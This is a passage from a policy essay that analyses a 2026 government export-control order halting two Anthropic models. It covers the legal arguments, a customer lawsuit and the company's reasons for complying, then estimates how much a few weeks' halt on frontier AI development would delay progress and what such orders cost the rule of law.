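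The provision on interim controls fits a worldwide restriction better because it is not tied to a list of countries, and it expressly allows the department to act by telling a single company that it needs a licence. However, Congress wrote it for emerging technologies that several agencies had together identified as essential to national security. On 18 June, members of the House wrote to ask the department which laws it was relying on and whether it had followed the interagency process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). A judge might have disagreed, at least about the interim controls.

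A bigger problem for the government was that using a model over the internet may not be an "export" at all. The deemed-export rule applies only when someone "releases" controlled technology. In 2016 the bureau explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely having potential access to technology is not one. The Harvard essay compares a model to machine-readable object code. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in America as a deemed export.

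The government's best reply concerned distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic itself had often warned that Chinese laboratories were extracting its models' abilities this way. If enough answers amount to the technology, selling answers looks more like exporting it. But officials had raised a different danger with Anthropic that Friday, and judges tend to be less persuaded by a theory that lawyers supply afterwards.

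Rozenshtein suggested another legal argument. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. A reply containing instructions for such a tool might therefore itself be an export, even though the model never leaves Anthropic's servers. This argument covers only dangerous replies, not the millions of harmless ones, so the government could justify a total ban only by showing that Anthropic's filters did not work. The letter also restricted the models themselves and did not mention their replies.

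Anthropic could also have claimed an exception for software that a company has already distributed widely, since hundreds of millions of people could use Fable. That claim is in tension with its best argument, that it has not exported the model because users never receive it. If users never receive the model, Anthropic has not distributed it either. But lawyers can present inconsistent arguments as alternatives, and Anthropic would have needed only one to succeed.

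Still, the letter had a firmer legal basis than most ways of ordering a halt. Export law clearly covers software and technical data, which is partly why Rozenshtein called the framework plausible, unlike the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The letter was a plausible control on the model's weights, but it was a stretch to apply export law to people typing questions. thezvi guessed that Anthropic would probably win if a judge ruled on whether the law reached that far, but doubted that one would, because the Export Control Reform Act rules out the usual grounds for challenging an agency.

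### A customer sues

The only lawsuit known to have challenged the letter came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software to help lawyers draft documents and manage cases. The software was built on Anthropic's models, and the company's developers included Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June, 11 days after the letter, it sued the federal government in Washington. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company asked the court to set the order aside and planned to request an injunction in the meantime.

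Legion described its harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It argued that AI advances too quickly for a company to regain the ground it loses during a suspension. Legion also said that it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It further invoked IEEPA's exemption for informational materials.

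The case ended before the court could decide any of this. The government partly lifted the order three days after Legion sued and withdrew it four days after that. Legion then dropped the case. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms that the case was dismissed after international access was restored. Diana Shutzer, one of the firm's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", and that question remains open.

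There is little sign that officials withdrew the order to escape a ruling. They had been negotiating for more than a week before Legion sued, and the talks were already producing results. But the withdrawal still avoided a ruling. If Legion had won a restraining order two days after suing, which is about as fast as a court moves, the government's order would have lasted 13 days. If the judge had taken 17 days, as Judge Lin did in California, the ruling would have come on 10 July, well after Fable's return.

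Legion might also have won relief only for itself. After *Trump v. CASA*, a judge who doubted the order might have told the government to let Anthropic serve Legion and its Canadian developers, but left the restriction in place for everyone else. Anthropic still couldn't have checked the nationality of its other users, so Fable would have stayed offline for most of them. The model was likely to return for the public only if Anthropic sued or a court set the whole order aside.

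### Why Anthropic obeyed

Anthropic had sued the Pentagon in March, but it did not go to court in June, even though it had a respectable legal argument and was losing access to its best product. When Legion sued, Anthropic pointed reporters to a statement that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to settle the matter quickly.

One reason Anthropic obeyed was the risk of prosecution. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. If each reply to a foreign user counted as a separate violation, the possible penalties would have grown quickly. Anthropic could in theory have kept serving customers from its American data centres and argued that this was not an export, but thezvi thought it would have been "utterly insane" to try. Obeying cost the company sales, but it created no new legal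 danger and left the company free to sue later.

Anthropic also could not have defied the order alone. Many customers reach its models through cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those companies would have had to decide whether to risk penalties, and Amazon was the one that had reported the problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised both developers and their customers to consider whether they needed their own checks on users' nationality. Even if a developer believes an order is unlawful, its suppliers may not be willing to risk defying it. For a halt to training, the relevant supplier would be the owner of the data centre, who has even less reason to take that risk.

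The company also depended on the government in other ways. Bove points to its federal contracts and its plans to sell shares to the public, after a funding round in May that valued it at $965 billion. Investors would worry about a company whose best product the government could switch off at any time. Winning in court would not remove that worry if officials resented the victory, because they could still cancel contracts and enforce other rules.

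Anthropic had particular reason to fear retaliation. Hegseth, who had announced the Pentagon's ban on the company, publicly celebrated the export order. White House officials insisted that the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the letter, but Anthropic's executives could not be sure of that in June, and thezvi thought a quick lawsuit might look like a declaration of war. In August Judge Lin found that the Pentagon's measures reflected a wish "to make a public example out of Anthropic" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*), though in September the D.C. Circuit upheld the related designation.

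Other companies learned from this too. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person familiar with the matter told Axios. OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 that month although the government had only requested it, so there was no order for a court to suspend. The company began the release on 26 June with a short list of partners the government had approved. Perez notes that OpenAI complied under protest and that the government's influence rested on voluntary agreements.

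Finally, a settlement looked possible and quicker than a lawsuit. Anthropic had called the affair a misunderstanding from the first evening. The government also wanted a way out, since a long ban on a leading American model would have shaken confidence in the whole industry. In the week after the letter, prediction markets put the chance of Fable's return by 1 July at about 55 per cent. Anthropic's successful case in California had taken 24 days from filing to the injunction taking effect, and export law offered weaker grounds for a claim. Suing would probably have ended the talks without producing a faster result.

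Some critics think Anthropic should have obeyed sooner. Officials demanded the takedown by telephone at 1 p.m. on the Friday, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the letter would never have followed if the company had moved to fix or pause access then. thezvi regarded the government's reasons as nonsense but still argued that a lab should take a model down when the White House asks, at least for a time, and dispute the reasons afterwards, because "there may come a day when the request is a lot less stupid."

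This is good advice if the emergency is real. A company that first demands proof may spend the most dangerous hours arguing, while a model taken offline for a weekend can be restored. But a telephone call leaves nothing for a judge to review, and officials who can get a product withdrawn by asking have little need to find legal authority. thezvi would make an exception if the officials plainly knew that their reason was false and the model might never return. A company with 90 minutes and no details would struggle to tell whether this exception applied. Anthropic ignored the call but obeyed the letter, which is roughly consistent with its stated view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

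### From two models to a general halt

The episode supports the argument that a doubtful order can buy time, because it is strong evidence that a developer will comply. The company had good lawyers, a plausible case and a recent history of suing, yet it obeyed within five hours and kept obeying until the order ended. The government never had to defend its reading of the law.

The episode is weaker evidence about the value of the time. Anthropic repaired something in those 19 days, but it could have trained the new classifier while Fable stayed online. The company's incentive to do so changed on 12 June. Before the letter, at least by the government's account, it regarded the bypass as trivial. Afterwards it could not sell its best model until officials were satisfied, so Lutnick gained bargaining power more than time. Keeping the model offline mattered in itself only if attackers would otherwise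 have used the bypass to do serious harm in those weeks, and the published evidence gives little reason to think so.

The order also did not stop AI development. Anthropic's other models stayed available. Its American staff could lawfully keep using Fable and Mythos for research inside the company, and the order did not prevent Anthropic from training a successor. Some of that work probably slowed because foreign researchers lost access and engineers spent weeks on talks and repairs. Anthropic's competitors faced no such order. Most of the internal research that worries supporters of a halt could continue.

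The method would also work less well against training. Lutnick could shut Fable down for everyone because Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign, but a laboratory knows its own employees' nationalities.

The biggest difference is that Anthropic could see how the order would end. Officials had named a fault, the company could fix it, and both sides wanted the product back on sale. If a president halted all frontier training because the technology was advancing too fast, developers could not fix the problem by training a classifier. Without hope of a settlement, a company would lose one of its best reasons for staying out of court. To get the same compliance, the government would have to tell each developer what it must do to resume training, and be ready to let it resume once it had done so.

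## How much would a few weeks' halt be worth?

A halt order lasting about a month would probably set frontier AI development back by one to two weeks. If it covered only large training runs, the setback might be less than two days. Delays this short are of little use to people who think society needs years to prepare for more capable AI. They could be worth much more if a developer had a specific fault to fix, or was days away from finishing a dangerous model.

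### A simple model of the delay

A president could not know in advance how long an order would last, so the place to start is its expected time in force. This is the average number of days for which developers would obey, allowing for the different ways the court case might go. To calculate it, take the chance that developers are still obeying on each day and add up those chances. Then multiply by the share of frontier work that the order stops, and by the share of the loss that developers never make up:

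Net delay = expected time in force × share of work stopped × share of the loss that lasts

The inputs in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a judge blocks the order at once, a 40 per cent chance that it ends on day 14, 25 per cent that it ends on day 30 and 15 per cent that it lasts until day 90. The chance that developers are still obeying is then 80 per cent for the first 14 days, 40 per cent for the next 16 and 15 per cent for the last 60. The expected halt is therefore 11.2 + 6.4 + 9 = 26.6 days. If the order stops 70 per cent of frontier work and 70 per cent of the lost time is never made up, the expected net delay is about 13 days.

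The outcomes vary widely around the average. In this example, there is a 60 per cent chance that the order is no longer in force by day 14, for a net delay of a week at most. Half of the expected time in force comes from the 15 per cent chance of a 90-day halt, which would produce a net delay of about six weeks.

The next table varies the invented inputs. The pessimistic case assumes a 50 per cent chance that a court blocks the order immediately, a 30 per cent chance that it does so on day 14, 15 per cent on day 30 and 5 per cent on day 90. The optimistic case keeps the original chances but extends the longest halt to 200 days, about as long as Anthropic waited for a final ruling in Washington.

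| Inputs | Expected time in force (days) | Net delay (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 26.6 | 13 |
| Pessimistic court case | 13.2 | 6 |
| Optimistic court case | 43.1 | 21 |
| Order stops only 30% of the work | 26.6 | 6 |
| Only 30% of the loss lasts | 26.6 | 6 |
| Pessimistic court case, 30% stopped, 30% lasts | 13.2 | 1 |
| Optimistic court case, 90% stopped, 90% lasts | 43.1 | 35 |

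Doubling any one of the three factors doubles the net delay. A government could therefore gain as much time by closing the gaps in a leaky order as by keeping the order in force through the courts for twice as long. A purely domestic halt would probably last two to five weeks against a determined developer, which gives a net delay of 7 to 17 days using the original 70 per cent figures.

### From days to progress

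AI advances quickly enough for a couple of weeks to make a noticeable difference. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance about sixfold a year. At that rate, progress over *d* days multiplies efficiency by 6 to the power of *d*/365. Efficiency would rise by about 10 per cent in 19 days, as long as Anthropic's Fable model was offline in June, by about 31 per cent in 55 days, the length of the 1952 steel seizure, and by about 7 per cent in the 13 days in the example.

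Each day of a halt is worth more if AI speeds up AI research. The most direct evidence that it does is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI.

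That estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Progress can also speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes an earlier near-doubling of the pace, in April 2024, that roughly coincided with the rise of models trained to reason step by step.

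Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, which speeds up research again. Allowing for this, Tadepalli estimates that AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by research computing power to the power of 0.45.

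The formula helps to explain why staff report bigger gains than METR found. In a March 2026 poll described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median researcher estimated that they produced about four times as much work with the company's best model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Under the formula, even a fourfold increase in labour, with no extra chips, would make progress only 2.1 times as fast.

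If algorithms are now improving at twice the rate that Ho and colleagues measured, 19 days is worth an algorithmic gain of about 20 per cent, and 55 days about 72 per cent. If research ran ten times faster, as in the emergency that Wasil and colleagues describe, 19 days would be worth a gain of about 2.5-fold. In that scenario, the previous generation of models had already made research two to three times faster, which is roughly METR's central estimate for Anthropic now.

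This gives a president a reason to wait, since a halt of the same length would delay much more progress at the later stage. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* in the thezvi newsletter, says a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. The tenfold stage could therefore be short, and officials who rely on redacted reports might not notice it in time.

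### How much work would stop?

Greenblatt's formula also gives a rough check on the assumption that a halt stops 70 per cent of the work. If an order cut a laboratory's research computing power by 90 per cent but left its staff alone, progress would continue at about 35 per cent of its normal pace, so the order would stop about 65 per cent of the work. Halving computing power would stop only about 27 per cent. Progress falls by a smaller percentage than computing power because people can still think, write code and choose their experiments more carefully.

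An order that cut computing power could also reduce labour by forbidding staff to use AI models for research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If a laboratory lost 90 per cent of its research computing power, and losing the models halved its effective labour, the order would stop about 76 per cent of its progress.

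A halt to research would be hard to enforce because companies use the same chips to serve customers and run experiments. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. Without such a system already in place, a government would have to take each company's word for how much research had stopped.

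An order that covered only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, would achieve very little. In late 2026 Anthropic chose to delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks while its other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much this would delay dangerous capabilities. The median was two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. At the same rate, the 26.6 days in the example would fall to less than two.

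*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, although it says computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for research. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, adds that the company used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A halt on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 reporting requirement, would have missed those models.

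A lower limit would work better at first but would weaken as training became more efficient. If an order capped training runs at a tenth of their current size, developers would need about 15 months to get back to today's results at a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, or under eight months at twice that pace. An order lasting a month would end long before then, but researchers would keep improving their methods while the big runs were stopped and would use the improvements in the next one.

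Developers can also improve a model after pretraining through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, doesn't capture this stage. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based partly on that measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such limits would help but other ways of slowing development would work better, partly because a developer could game the measure. If a halt order covered only one kind of training, developers would have a reason to shift their effort to another.

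### How much would developers win back?

Whether laboratories can make up lost time depends partly on why research is speeding up. If better AI is speeding it up, a complete halt delays the better AI too, and every later milestone moves back by the full length of the halt. But if research is speeding up because companies are buying more chips, those chips keep arriving during the halt. A laboratory that loses 26 days of computing and afterwards has 20 per cent more chips can redo the lost work in about 22 days, recovering four. METR and Tadepalli disagree about what caused Anthropic's acceleration, and more of the delay would last if AI caused a larger share of it.

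A laboratory ordered to halt would lose the computing time its idle chips would have provided, but none of its earlier work, since it can resume a saved training run. If the order only cut off new chips, a company with a stockpile or a full data centre might not feel the shortage for months, by which time a court would probably have ruled.

Companies might rush to recover their position after a halt. A developer that had lost a month could shorten its safety tests, and one that expected a second order could hurry to finish a run before it arrived. According to a comment on *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, if progress partly returns to its earlier trend, "powerful AI is delayed but crunch time is shortened." Safety researchers would have more weeks in total but fewer with the most advanced models, which they most need to study. This effect would be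 small after a halt of a few weeks, but worse if presidents kept issuing orders and courts kept lifting them.

### Rivals and foreign laboratories

An order that leaves out a competitor can delay the frontier by no more than the time that competitor is behind the leader. If two companies are level and the order stops only one, the frontier keeps moving. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A halt therefore has to cover every leading American company, but if it lasts only a few weeks, it could leave out Chinese companies.

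In a reply to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, StanislavKrym gives a more specific figure of six months for the American lead. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, had a capability score that an American model first exceeded on 23 April. Abu Baker argues that a slowdown of about a month would not risk the American lead. A net delay of 13 days would use up about 7 per cent of a six-month lead.

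A halt might use up less of the American lead, because Chinese companies learn from American ones. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would leave Chinese companies with less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. This effect would take time to appear, though. During a short halt, Chinese developers could keep distilling models already on sale.

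The better objection is that a lead gives a country room to slow down when its systems become dangerous, and an early halt uses up some of that room. Abu Baker's argument works for one short halt, but a president who ordered several would have to count the total time lost. If American companies expected repeated orders, they would also have more reason to move work to data centres abroad, where an order covering only domestic sites would not apply.

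### What could people do with the time?

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes between restraint, progress on safety techniques, and the ability to judge how dangerous a system is. A halt provides only restraint. It makes AI safer if somebody uses the time to work on the other two.

Two weeks is long enough to repair a known fault, as Anthropic roughly did with its classifier in June, or to restrict access to a model's weights. Software maintainers could also fix some of their most serious flaws before a model better at hacking appeared, but they would not have time to fix them all. *When AI builds itself* reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, and that repairing them had become the bottleneck.

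Some research could also fit into two weeks, if the order allowed it. In an experiment that Anthropic describes, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do in about a week of work. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. Ten agents working around the clock could do that much work in less than four days. But the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

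A halt that banned all research use of AI would have stopped this experiment too. An exemption for safety work would allow it, but developers could then describe much of their ordinary research as safety work. The order's drafters would have to choose between a larger net delay and more safety research during the halt.

A developer could do more substantial work in two months. Anthropic wanted its own six-week delay mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of its next model, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. But METR's outside assessment took 11 weeks with the company's cooperation, so a similar review that began on the day of a halt would not finish in two months.

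Six months would be long enough to write new safety rules, as happened in the Gulf after Deepwater Horizon, and perhaps to pass a law or start on an international agreement. Few legally doubtful orders would last that long. Barnett and Scher divide a global halt into an emergency response, a short-term pause of months to years in which governments work out lasting arrangements, and a moratorium of years or longer. A halt that a court is likely to end within weeks would cover only the emergency response.

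Preparation could make a short halt more useful. Wasil and colleagues recommend that the government write emergency plans, hold regular drills and place auditors inside AI companies before a crisis. Without this preparation, officials might spend much of a two-week halt finding out what each company was training and whom to call.

Timing can matter more than any of these tasks. If a laboratory is five days from finishing a model that its own tests suggest it cannot control, even a ten-day halt gives engineers and officials a chance to examine the evidence before anyone uses the model. The delay formula does not account for this because it treats every day as equally valuable. A halt that prevented one disastrous decision would be worth having even if the developer made up all the lost time by the following month. But a government that can see only published models probably would not know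 when to order such a halt.

Talks already under way could also raise the value of a short halt. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A halt might help diplomats build on that contact. But Chinese officials can follow American court cases, and an order that judges are expected to lift in three weeks would do little to convince them that the United States will show restraint.

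### Are short halts worthless, or worse?

Many people who want AI slowed down would consider 13 days far too little. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting research on new capabilities to 15 per cent of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, but they expect that this won't be enough unless governments use the year to agree on something more durable.

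A modest rule that applied to every new model would also achieve more than a single two-week halt. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to study a requirement that companies wait before using each new frontier model for their own research. In the project's model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126.

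Supporters of a halt can accept these figures and still want one in an emergency, because they would expect it only to contain the danger, not end it. Their case is weaker if the danger is a general acceleration of AI development, because the situation would be much the same after the order ended as before it began.

*AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a pause would harm safety research because work on alignment and work on capabilities are almost inseparable. It cites the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and relied on theory and toy experiments. This is a reasonable warning about a freeze lasting years, but it applies much less to a halt of a few weeks in 2026, provided the order lets researchers use existing models, which are already capable and far from fully understood.

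Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends voluntary pauses by a single company, which moves staff from capability research to alignment and products and resumes training if others do not follow. A government could also limit the damage by encouraging the same transfer during a compulsory halt. People who changed jobs for three weeks would not achieve much in that time, but some might stay in their new roles.

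Another worry is that AI development might not restart properly. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that rapid progress depends on a flow of investment that would be hard to revive, so a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period of little money and slow progress. But KatjaGrace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that people are unlikely to forget about a technology this valuable, and that regulating dangerous AI too little would be far worse than regulating it too much.

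*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* distinguishes past moratoriums that were soon lifted, such as the one on recombinant DNA research in 1974, from those that lawmakers turned into indefinite bans. A legally doubtful halt is more likely to be short, because its weak legal basis makes it both vulnerable in court and hard to extend. Even a short halt might scare investors, since they would consider the chance of further orders as well as the lost weeks.

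The remaining drawback is that everyone waits longer for the benefits of AI. Amodei, whose father died a few years before doctors could cure his disease, still argues for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Critics cannot easily claim both that a halt would barely delay AI and that it would greatly delay cures. If the net delay is 13 days, the medicines that depend on future models should arrive about 13 days late. But if the order also takes existing models away from customers, then for as long as it is in force, hospitals and security teams lose tools they already use.

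## What would it cost the rule of law?

A halt order that gained a week or two could damage the legal system for much longer. Any order that loses in court does some harm, but the officials who issued this one would also, unusually, be relying on the time judges need to enforce the law. Defenders of emergency power have long argued that a government may sometimes go further than the law allows, as long as somebody judges it afterwards.

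### Acting without the law's permission

In his *Second Treatise of Government*, the English philosopher John Locke defined prerogative as a ruler's power to act for the public good without the law's direction, "and sometimes even against it". His example is pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading. The law forbids this, but Locke thought it might deserve a pardon or even a reward. He argued that rulers need this power because legislatures are not always sitting, are too large to act quickly and cannot foresee every accident.

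This argument is weaker for AI than it was for the fire. Congress meets for most of the year and can vote within days if it wants to. A danger that appeared overnight might still develop too fast for Congress to act, but a president could hardly say that about one people had been discussing since the summer.

Congress was not in session when the American Civil War began in April 1861. President Lincoln called out the militia, blockaded Southern ports and then enlarged the army without congressional approval. On 15 April he summoned Congress to meet on 4 July, which gave him 80 days before it could overrule him. In his *July 4th Message to Congress*, Lincoln said he had taken the later military steps, "whether strictly legal or not", trusting that Congress would ratify them. He also said he believed he had done nothing beyond Congress's power to authorise.

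Lincoln had also let the army detain people without the usual court review, known as habeas corpus. He asked whether "all the laws but one" should go unexecuted to avoid violating that one, and whether letting the government fall would break his oath. He went on to deny that he had broken any law, though people often quote the passage as a defence of doing so. He argued that the Constitution allows the suspension of habeas corpus during a rebellion and does not say who may order it.

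Lincoln was therefore more candid about the army than about the detentions. According to the editor's introduction to Lincoln's *Message to Congress in Special Session*, Congress legalised the military measures that August, with Radical Republicans leading the support. Congress did not pass a law on habeas corpus until March 1863.

The legal scholar Oren Gross has proposed a procedure for such cases, the extra-legal measures model. Under this model, described in *Extra-legality and the ethic of political responsibility* (Gross, 2008), officials who act outside the law in an extreme emergency openly admit it and accept the consequences. The public or its elected representatives then decide whether to approve what they did or punish them for it. Because officials cannot know the verdict in advance, they should hesitate before acting. Critics object that this leaves officials in a "legal black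 hole". Gross answers that the admission keeps them accountable, since they may have to make legal and political amends.

The threat of punishment is weak against a president. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that former presidents have at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for official acts. A president in a second term cannot run again, and any president can pardon the subordinates who carried out the order. The remaining deterrents are impeachment and damage to the president's reputation.

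Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, also legal scholars, doubt that law restrains presidents much. In *The Executive Unbound* they argue that only the executive has the information and speed to handle a modern crisis, that courts and legislatures mostly defer to it, and that the main restraints on it are public opinion and elections. On this view, a legally doubtful halt order would do little damage to the rule of law, and the president should worry mainly about whether voters would accept it. But judges ended the emergency tariffs and the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic, and the government obeyed both rulings. Those cases suggest that the law does restrain presidents, but slowly.

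### Would the order be candid?

A halt order that depends on court delay fails Gross's test in its plain form, because the test requires officials to admit that they broke the law. The president's lawyers would instead tell a judge that the order was lawful, even though the president privately expected to lose.

A president who admitted that the order was illegal would also defeat its purpose, because developers would have little reason to obey it and a judge could suspend it the same day. The order gains time only because companies and courts assume that the government believes its own legal claims. Using that assumption to gain three weeks would make them trust the government's claims less for every later order, including lawful ones.

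But a president who doubts that an order is legal, without knowing it to be illegal, could at least be open about the doubt. The president could publish the best legal argument, admit that it may well fail, explain what the extra time is for and promise to obey the courts. President Biden did part of this in August 2021, when he publicly doubted that the eviction ban would survive. The Supreme Court did not mention the remark, so his frankness may have done little harm. But an AI order would not have the stay that protected the eviction ban, and a judge might act faster after hearing the president predict defeat.

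Officials would also have to be candid about the facts, because the public cannot judge whether an emergency justified an order if the evidence is secret. The June letter to Anthropic fell short because it contained no reasons and its wording about foreigners hid the aim of withdrawing the model from everyone.

### A precedent for later presidents

Locke warned that when good rulers made exceptions for the public good, a later "weak and ill prince" would treat the powers they had used as his by right.

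The best-known American statement of this point is Justice Robert Jackson's dissent in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). The Supreme Court had upheld a conviction under the military orders that removed Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Jackson warned that the principle it had approved "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any later official with a plausible claim of urgent need.

Jackson, whom critics of a halt order could quote, objected mainly to the court's ruling. He thought an unconstitutional military order was unlikely to outlast the emergency, but a judicial opinion justifying it would. By that reasoning, a halt order that loses in court does less damage to the rule of law than one that a nervous judge upholds on a strained reading of the law.

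For example, President Nixon put a 10 per cent surcharge on imports in August 1971. It lasted about four months, but an appeals court upheld it in 1975 under a wartime trade law. Two years later Congress reused the relevant wording in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The government relied on the 1975 ruling to defend the emergency tariffs of 2025, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument only after those tariffs had been in force for more than a year.

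An order that the government withdraws before any ruling sets no judicial precedent, but it does show officials that the method works. The government withdrew the June letter before any ruling, so the months that followed are the best available test of whether one discretionary order encourages more.

### What followed the June letter

The White House did gain more control over AI releases. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at officials' request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In early August the administration finished a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models before release, which Executive Order 14,409 had called for.

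The Trump administration has not published its AI testing framework. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) complained that officials had not disclosed the framework's contents, the companies taking part or its legal basis. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government still declined to produce key documents.

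On 30 October the government said that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the records, which include the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The earliest message is dated 25 June, 13 days after the letter to Anthropic. When asked for the framework's legal authority, officials pointed to a draft of the executive order from May, which they also withheld. They argued that releasing the records could endanger national security and reveal confidential customer lists. No court appears to have ruled on these claims.

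This shows that officials have been deciding who gets early access to frontier models under rules the public cannot read, but it does not show what those rules require. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that some cheaper models are exempt. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unsettled which models the rules cover and whether they prevent developers from sharing those models with foreign governments.

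The sequence does not prove that the June letter caused any of this. The executive order came before the letter, and the framework met a deadline that had already been set. Officials were also improvising well before June. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report that the White House called off the first signing ceremony for the order about three hours beforehand, after David Sacks telephoned the president. Seventeen days before the letter to Anthropic, they warned that without an orderly process the White House would respond to an AI threat with whatever it could "cook up in short order", which they called "a recipe for overreach".

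The letter probably made it riskier to refuse a request. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the letter an implicit threat to every future frontier model. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning think tank, argues that the executive order had created involuntary licensing from the start and treats the Fable shutdown and the GPT-5.6 request as confirmation. Neither quotes an official using the letter to persuade another company. The evidence that one order made the next easier is therefore circumstantial, though OpenAI almost certainly knew what had happened to its rival two weeks earlier.

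### Rewarding friends and punishing critics

A president who can stop AI development on doubtful authority can also choose which developers to stop. In August, Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, although the D.C. Circuit later upheld a related measure.

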